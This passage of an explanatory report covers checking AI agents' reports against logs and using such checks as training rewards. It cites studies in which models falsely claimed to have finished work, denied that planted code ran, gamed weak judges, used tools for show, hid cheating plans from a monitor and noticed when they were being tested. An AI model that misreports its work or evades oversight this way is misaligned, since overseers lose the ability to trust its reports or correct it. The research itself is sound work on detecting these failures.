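| 10:02:11 | Authorization server | A user approved this recipient and attachment |
| 10:02:14 | Agent's log | The agent called its email tool |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | The email went to that recipient with that attachment |

The gateway computes a hash of the attachment itself, so the match doesn't depend on the agent's description. In the onboarding test, an agent said it had attached the employee handbook, and such a record would have shown that the file was missing. In the invented case, the firm has lost the hour of server logs covering another email, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

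The gateway also lists four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that the harness didn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Telling these apart would require the gateway to record which program sent each message. Giving the agent its own account would also help.

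Missing entries matter most when a claim covers every action of some kind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a log from the agent's side can't establish such a claim if it may omit actions. The proof compares two possible histories:

1. In one history, a person approved every email, and the log lists them all.
2. In the other, the agent also sent an unapproved email, and the log omits it.

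The two logs are identical, so a checker who reads only the log must give both the same verdict. That verdict has to be "log cannot decide", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Likewise, to support the billing agent's claim that it emailed finance once, the checker needs a record that would contain any second email, however the agent sent it.

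### A planted file that ran without appearing in reports

An end check can also miss an event that left no lasting trace. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using a feature of Python called module shadowing. When a Python program imports a module, a file of ready-made code, Python may search the working folder before its own library. If the folder contains a file with the same name as a library module, Python can load that file instead.

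The researchers gave agents a routine data-processing task in a folder that contained such a file. When Python loaded it, the file wrote a marker to disk and then passed on the functions of the real module, so the agent's program kept working. Fifteen models each did the task three times in two versions, for a total of 90 trials:

| Version | How Python usually came to load the file | Trials in which the planted code ran |
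|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent's own program imported the module | 23 of 45 |
| Indirect | A library that the program used imported the module | 39 of 45 |

In the indirect version, agents explicitly imported the planted module in only 8 of 45 trials, so the tool-call log would often contain just an ordinary Python command and its normal output, without the name of the module that caused the problem.

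Yang and colleagues combined two records. Their test platform logged each command with its time and output, and a file monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, moved or deleted in the working folder and at the marker's location. They counted the planted code as having run only if both records confirmed it. By matching the times, they could also identify which command had run the code and count repeated runs. In 45 of the 62 trials where the code ran, it ran again at a later step.

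In 49 of the 62 trials, the agent's final report didn't mention the security problem. Three of the other 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the records showed 2, 6 and 19 runs. In the trial with 19 runs, GLM-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run.

Many of the silent agents had noticed something. Agents expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials and explicitly recognised the shadowing in 28, counting remarks made after the code had run. In the 16 trials where the agent expressed no awareness, it may not have known there was anything to report. A false denial could also be an honest mistake, since the agent's program worked normally. The file records show that the denials were false, but not what the agents believed.

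The final state of the marker file did not reliably show whether the planted code had run. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four. GPT-5.6 Luna removed it in one trial and replaced it with a summary of the task in another. In one trial where the planted code never ran, an agent wrote its own report to the marker's location, which left a file there.

A simpler check, based only on the state of the marker, agreed with the full audit in every trial except that last one (89 of 90). The check presumably used the monitor's history of the marker, though Yang and colleagues don't say so, because a search for the file at the end would have missed the six that agents had deleted. If so, the file monitor was enough to establish whether the code had run in all but one trial. The command log corrected that one verdict and showed which steps were responsible.

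The trials, six per model, used one simple harness and a planted file, so the rates don't apply to agents' ordinary work. Results also differed between models, and GPT-6 Astra never ran the planted code because it always started Python from outside the folder.

### What signatures and hash chains prove

A harness can protect its log against later changes with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before:

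`entry[i].previous = H(entry[i−1])`

Here `H` turns an entry into a short fingerprint. If someone edits entry 2, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the value in entry 3. They could hide the edit by recalculating every later entry, so a well-designed system also signs the entries with a secret key or stores a recent fingerprint elsewhere.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with fingerprints published on a blockchain, a public record that the agent's operator can't rewrite. The system adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. On artificial workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without false alarms. The paper calls completeness a "non-goal" because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

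Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, proposes a format for signed records of agent actions and lists what they don't prove. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. Applied to entry 5 of the billing log, where the email tool returned "queued", a valid signed chain would answer these questions:

| Question | Does the chain answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the entry since the harness signed it? | Yes, if the key is safe |
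| Has anyone removed an entry from the middle? | Yes, if nobody has rebuilt and re-signed the chain |
| Has anyone removed entries from the end? | Only if someone else holds a later entry or fingerprint |
| Did the harness log every call? | No |
| Is the recorded time correct? | No |
| Did the tool really return "queued"? | No, only that the harness recorded it |
| Did the email arrive? | No |

The same limits apply to Basu's signed tool receipts. Logs can also be incomplete because of how a harness exposes its events. For example, Kim and colleagues warn that the Codex hooks LEDGER relies on may not cover every way the agent can use a tool.

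Dai and colleagues tested whether an unaltered log can still be false. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs.

A second record kept outside the harness, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, exposed all 28 false logs. It stores every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log to find events missing from the log, as well as log entries with no match in the ledger, which may be invented.

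In a later test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before they collected the records. The program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it did find SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them. Language models that read the logs without the ledger did much worse in an earlier test. One detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered logs, and another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

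The ledger's record of processes also revealed a kind of silent tool error. In 14 runs, the researchers altered any failing test output to show a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false output, but the ledger had also stored the test process's exit status, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it too. The model's provider may keep its own copy of each exchange, which a checker can compare with the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the later test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Those copies can confirm what the model requested and what the harness sent it, but a checker still needs the process records, or must inspect the files or remote service, to establish what the tools did.

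## Using log checks as a reward signal in training

Developers can also compare reports with logs while they train a model, and give lower scores to reports that the logs contradict. This could make false reports rarer, but it could also teach the model to write reports and commands that pass the check even when the reports are false.

Much of an agent's training uses reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, one round goes like this:

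1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like those that scored above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose two attempts end with "all tests pass", but the agent ran the tests in only one of them. A grader that reads only the reports gives both the same reward. If the agent admits in a third attempt that it couldn't run the tests and gets a lower reward, training makes such admissions less likely.

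Giving the grader the transcript helps only if the grader uses the evidence in it. The model judges that Advani tested could read the whole conversation, but they rated runs with confident claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had succeeded. When runs had no closing message, the judges favoured longer sequences of calls. Training with such judges would reward confident wording or unnecessary calls.

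### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks when it hadn't, or invented past experiences. OpenAI thinks models can learn this behaviour during reinforcement learning, because an attempt that tricks the grader gets a high reward.

For gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

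- coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access
- tasks that needed a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests that lacked something essential, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

When a task is entirely impossible, the grader doesn't need a log to recognise a false claim of success. OpenAI then measured how often each model's responses were deceptive:

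| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, and the training may have carried over less well to other situations. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, the share of such questions that the model recognised rose only from 44% to 53%. In a representative set of real conversations, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

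False claims persisted in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. In one case from internal use, OpenAI's monitor reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When challenged, the model found that its script had assigned the expected answer rather than obtaining it from the integral. A log could show that the script ran successfully and output the right number, so a checker would have had to read the script to find the problem.

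In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did so about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding test.

Training on impossible tasks may not help much with work that is possible but tedious, where skipping a step produces no error. In OverclaimBench, where every review was feasible, GPT-5.6 Sol still claimed full coverage in 58% of its incomplete reviews.

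### Rewarding an honest account separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the model did its task. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, a report on its own answer. The confession lists:

- the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- whether the answer followed each of them
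- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke a rule or made a false claim.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

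OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Since the total includes cases where the model had nothing to confess, the share of violations it failed to confess was higher. If it had broken instructions in half the cases, that share would have been 8.8%.

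OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which got worse according to a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. Apparently, admitting that it had exploited the judge was an easier way to earn the confession reward than making up another false account.

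The method needs no record of what the model did. According to OpenAI, it works because a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. A log check could test that explanation directly for claims about actions. It could also find some mistakes that confessions miss. Most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising that something had gone wrong. A confession also leaves the original report unchanged, so the user has to see both.

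Elkoussy and Perez did use a log to calculate a reward. They wrote weighted rules about which tools an agent should call, in what order and with what arguments, and scored each run by the rules it followed:

`score = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)`

This score made up half the reward. The other half depended on getting the right answer and on how closely the calls matched a correct example. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained on 300 examples with simple arithmetic tools. On kinds of task it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance with the rules by 17.5.

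A score calculated from a log can therefore work as a reward, at least on a small scale. But the experiment rewarded agents for following a prescribed procedure, not for describing their work truthfully. It left out the researchers' rule that every name and number in an answer must appear in a tool output.

### When a false claim pays

Whether training discourages false claims depends on the rewards as well as on the accuracy of the checker. Let a claim of success earn `r` if the checker doesn't flag it and cost `c` if it does, and let an honest admission of failure earn `h`. If the checker catches a false claim with probability `d`, the average reward for making one is:

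`(1 − d)r − dc`

A false claim pays when this is greater than `h`, which is the same as:

`d < (r − h) / (r + c)`

The table gives the detection rate below which false claims pay when `r` is 1:

| Reward for admission (`h`) | Penalty for a flagged claim (`c`) | False claims pay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |

If training neither rewards admission nor penalizes false claims, an agent can expect to gain reward by making false claims unless the checker catches all of them. A penalty of 1 for each caught false claim and a small reward for admission reduce the necessary detection rate to 40%, which a much weaker checker could achieve.

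Both adjustments have limits. A high reward for admitting failure gives the agent less reason to attempt hard tasks. If success earns 1, admitting failure earns 0.5, and the agent has a 10% chance of success, trying raises its average reward by only 0.05 compared with giving up at once. If training also penalises long runs, the agent may learn to give up.

A heavy penalty can make an agent afraid to report real success. If the checker wrongly flags a true claim with probability `f`, the claim earns an average of `(1 − f)r − fc`. For reporting success to be better than falsely admitting failure, `f` has to be below the same threshold. The rewards therefore favour honesty in both directions when:

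`f < (r − h) / (r + c) < d`

If `h` is 0.2 and the false-alarm rate is 3%, a penalty of 26 or more would give the agent a higher expected reward for reporting failure than for reporting success, even when it had succeeded.

Training may demand a much better checker than the formula suggests. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with a detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of a log. They created about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an executive asks an app's assistant about recent problems, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the assistant's instructions. The experiment had four steps:

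1. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples, for which they knew which answers were deceptive.
2. They ran it on the rest, and assigned 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.
3. They used these points to simulate which answer a human rater would choose in each pair.
4. They trained models on those choices and measured how often the models lied.

With these points, the threshold is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or about 33%. But models trained with GRPO mostly lied until the detector caught roughly 70% of lies, and under some conditions more than 85% of their answers were deceptive. The comparison is rough because GRPO used a second model's estimates of the rewards. Part of the gap is also likely due to the formula using the same detection rate for every lie, when a model that writes its own answers during training can find the kinds of lie that the detector usually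 misses.

Cundy and Gleave got better results with DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers and gives the model less chance to explore. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or when training strongly penalised departures from the original model, which developers had already trained to be honest.

A log checker's detection rate varies in the same way. The checker can easily catch a citation of a tool call that doesn't exist, but a claim about tests whose exit status was lost in a pipe is much harder to check. Developers should therefore compare the threshold with the detection rate for the false claims that are hardest to detect, not with the average rate.

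### What false alarms do to training

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims during training and 50 are false. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones would flag 45 false claims and about 28 true ones, so nearly two in five penalties would be for true claims.

This share grows if the training works:

| False claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
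|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | About 28 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | About 30 | 23% |

The same effect makes published accuracy figures hard to apply. OpenAI estimated from an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations that 81% of its reasoning monitor's flags were correct. If deception was more common in that set than in ordinary use, a smaller share of flags would be correct in ordinary use.

Random false alarms would mostly add noise and slow training down, but a log checker's mistakes tend to affect some ways of working more than others. For example, a checker that ignores subagents' logs will flag true claims by agents that delegate. Training would then discourage delegation, even though delegation made the reviews more complete in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues.

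One remedy is to confirm each flag before applying a penalty, for example by inspecting the files or the service's own record. If this second check confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, about 40 correct and 3 wrong flags would remain. The overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%, still well above the 40% threshold.

### How to score the four verdicts

A "supported" result can receive the full reward, and a "contradicted" or "no matching entry" result can receive the penalty. But the reward should be given for the report as a whole rather than for each supported claim, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by listing trivial actions.

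The score for "log cannot decide" matters most, because an agent can often influence whether it gets that verdict. Call this score `u`:

- An agent that has not done the work gains by making a claim the log can't settle if `u` is greater than `h`.
- An agent that has done the work can run a follow-up check, which costs `k` in time and tokens, to turn the verdict into "supported". This pays if `r − k` is greater than `u`.

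It therefore makes sense to set `u` no higher than `h`, the reward for admitting failure. If `r` is 1 and both `h` and `u` are 0.2, an unsupported claim earns no more than an admission, and an agent that has done the work can gain up to 0.8 by checking it.

If a claim that the log neither supports nor contradicts earned the same reward as a "supported" one, an agent would have no reason to replace `python migrate.py; echo done` with a command that shows whether the migration worked. If it were penalized as heavily as a "contradicted" one, the agent would lose as much for a true claim it had no way to confirm as for a lie.

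Even a low `u` is less unfair to the billing agent than it may seem, because the agent can change its wording. It probably can't see finance's mailbox, but it can make a claim that the log supports, such as "The mail service accepted the message, but I haven't confirmed delivery." That sentence should earn the full reward if the task was only to send the email, and somewhat less if the task was to make sure finance received it.

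Developers can also reduce the number of undecided verdicts by training agents in simulated services they control. In Li's LIMBO, for example, a grader could count actual effects instead of inferring them from timeouts and retries.

### Side effects

| Behaviour | What would encourage it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting failure | A reward for admission on impossible tasks | Observed in gpt-5-thinking |
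| Lying in ways the checker misses | A checker with blind spots | Observed with a lie detector, not a log checker |
| Using tools for show | A reward for the presence of a call | Observed in GPT-5.1 |
| Writing vaguer reports | Penalties that apply only to specific claims | Prediction |
| Making fewer claims | A risk of penalty for every claim | Prediction |
| Using clearer commands and follow-up checks | A low score for "log cannot decide" | Prediction |

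GPT-5.1 is the closest example to an agent running a command only to leave a log entry. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in the GPT-5 series deployments it studied.

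A checker that looked only at tool names would have found a browser call and accepted the claim to have searched. Rewarding any successful call that contains `pytest` could similarly reward a false claim to have run tests, because `pytest --version` returns 0 without running any. To avoid this, the grader would have to apply the full rules for checking a test run.

Vagueness is harder to prevent because a vague sentence may not claim any action. A grader can easily check "All 44 billing tests pass" against the log, but not "the billing code should now work." Reports with fewer claims would also give the grader less to check, and reports already leave out much of what their readers might need. A grader could require every report to answer fixed questions, such as which tests the agent ran and which errors it left unresolved, and treat a missing answer like a false one. OpenAI's confessions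 use a version of this idea, since part of their reward depends on listing every relevant instruction.

Clearer commands and follow-up checks would be the most useful change, because they would improve both the log and the report. This change is plausible because Elkoussy and Perez's model learned to make required calls in unfamiliar tasks. However, their rules specified those calls, whereas an agent rewarded for supported claims would have to work out which check to run.

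### Whether to keep the check for evaluation

Some researchers would keep checks like these out of training altogether. If developers use a log check only for evaluation, a fall in contradicted claims suggests that reports have become more accurate, but once they train on it, the fall could mean that the model has learned what the checker misses. Cundy and Gleave agree that training against a monitor generally seems unwise, because the model's best strategy is still to lie when it can avoid detection. They cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, and the model changed its reasoning to avoid setting off the monitor.

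Models may also become better at working out what a grader rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models' reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. This reasoning increased during some reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw a slight increase while training GPT-6 Astra, though the change varied between datasets.

One argument against leaving the log out of training is that doing so doesn't remove the pressure to deceive, because a grader that reads only the report still rewards false claims. It is also difficult to keep log checks out of training. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human raters an alarm for deception is equivalent to training with the detector, since the alarm affects their ratings. In the same way, a developer who shows raters the results of a log check is training on those results.

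A log is also harder to manipulate than a model's stated reasoning. To make a false claim about tests look true, an agent has to produce a log entry that resembles a real test run. If the grader reads the full entry, faking one can take about as much work as running the tests. OpenAI found that a monitor reading only the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol missed some cases with broken tools or impossible tasks. In its reasoning, the model treated the failure as temporary or even planned to disclose it, but its final answer presented unverified work as complete. Comparing the answer with the log could catch those cases without access to the reasoning.

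These arguments are reasons to use log checks in training where they are most reliable, such as for test results and file edits, and to reserve other evidence for evaluation. For example, if the training reward relies on the harness's log, the evaluation could use process records and the remote service's log. A model that had learned to exploit gaps in the harness's log would then do worse in the evaluation than in training.

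OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra by building some of its alignment tests after training had finished. Two of these tested whether the model respects restrictions, not whether its reports are true. A new test doesn't help if the model behaves better whenever it suspects it is being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, at least when the model expressed it.
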